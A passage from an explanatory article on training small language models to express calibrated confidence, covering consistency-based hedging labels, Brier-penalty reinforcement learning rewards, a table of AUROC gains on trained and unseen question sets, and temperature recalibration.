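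Cacioli describes the result as compressing the model's consistency over ten replies, which had an AUROC of 0.999, into a single stated number. But that signal is based on how many replies were correct, which requires the answer key. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would be perfectly consistent and still get a target of 5%. The model therefore could not reach 0.999 by looking at its own replies.

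*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes a way to train models to hedge without an answer key, using labels based only on how often a model's sampled replies contradict each other. On obscure factual questions, faithfulness, the match between hedges and consistency, rose from 0.53 to 0.79 in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and from 0.52 to 0.78 in the 13-billion-parameter version. The larger model's accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 points. The trained models still sound certain when they give the same wrong answer consistently.

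### Rewards that punish confident errors

Reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies instead of copying examples, can train the answer and the confidence together. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives a model no reason to admit doubt. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a Brier penalty:

reward = y − (y − c)².

If an answer is right with probability p, the model's expected reward is highest when it states a confidence of c = p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model also gains by answering more accurately. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

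According to *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), which also uses reinforcement learning, the trained model gave much lower confidence to its wrong answers without losing accuracy. Rescaling can't do that unless the wrong answers already had lower confidence than the right ones.

### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

The next table covers the six small models trained on right and wrong answers. It compares their AUROC on the kind of question used in training with their AUROC on other question sets. Jang and colleagues tested two other sets, Li and colleagues tested four, and Cacioli tested one.

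| Model | Study | Trained kind: before, after | Other sets: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Jang and colleagues | 0.496, 0.677 | 0.570, 0.610 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Jang and colleagues | 0.506, 0.813 | 0.517, 0.678 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Cacioli | 0.554, 0.774 | 0.535, 0.616 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Li and colleagues | 0.686, 0.718 | 0.598, 0.678 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Li and colleagues | 0.688, 0.738 | 0.568, 0.658 |
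| Ministral 8B | Li and colleagues | 0.520, 0.791 | 0.522, 0.654 |

Every model improved on questions unlike its training set, but none went above 0.68 on them. The smallest model gained the least, perhaps because it had less to transfer, though one model isn't enough evidence for this.

The Gemma figure needs particular caution. After training on trivia, the model's accuracy on MMLU exam questions rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, higher than the 74.5% that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The training taught no exam knowledge, so it is unlikely to have caused this rise. The trained model replied in a different format, which Cacioli read with a different program, so some of the change may come from how the model presented its answers or how the program read them.

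The choice of training questions also affects a model's stated confidence on new ones. When Li and colleagues trained the Llama model on mathematics, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.231, compared with 0.041 when they trained it on HotpotQA itself. The higher figure is half the untrained model's ECE, but still too high to take the model's stated confidence at face value.

Recalibration can correct the remaining error in such cases. After Cacioli's second training run, Gemma 3 4B stated either 5% or 95% confidence on nearly every trivia question. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5%, and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. A single temperature of about 2.4 would turn those statements into 23% and 77%. Before training, no temperature could have separated the two groups, because the model stated the same high confidence for almost all its answers. Fitting the temperature still requires questions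 of the new kind with known answers.
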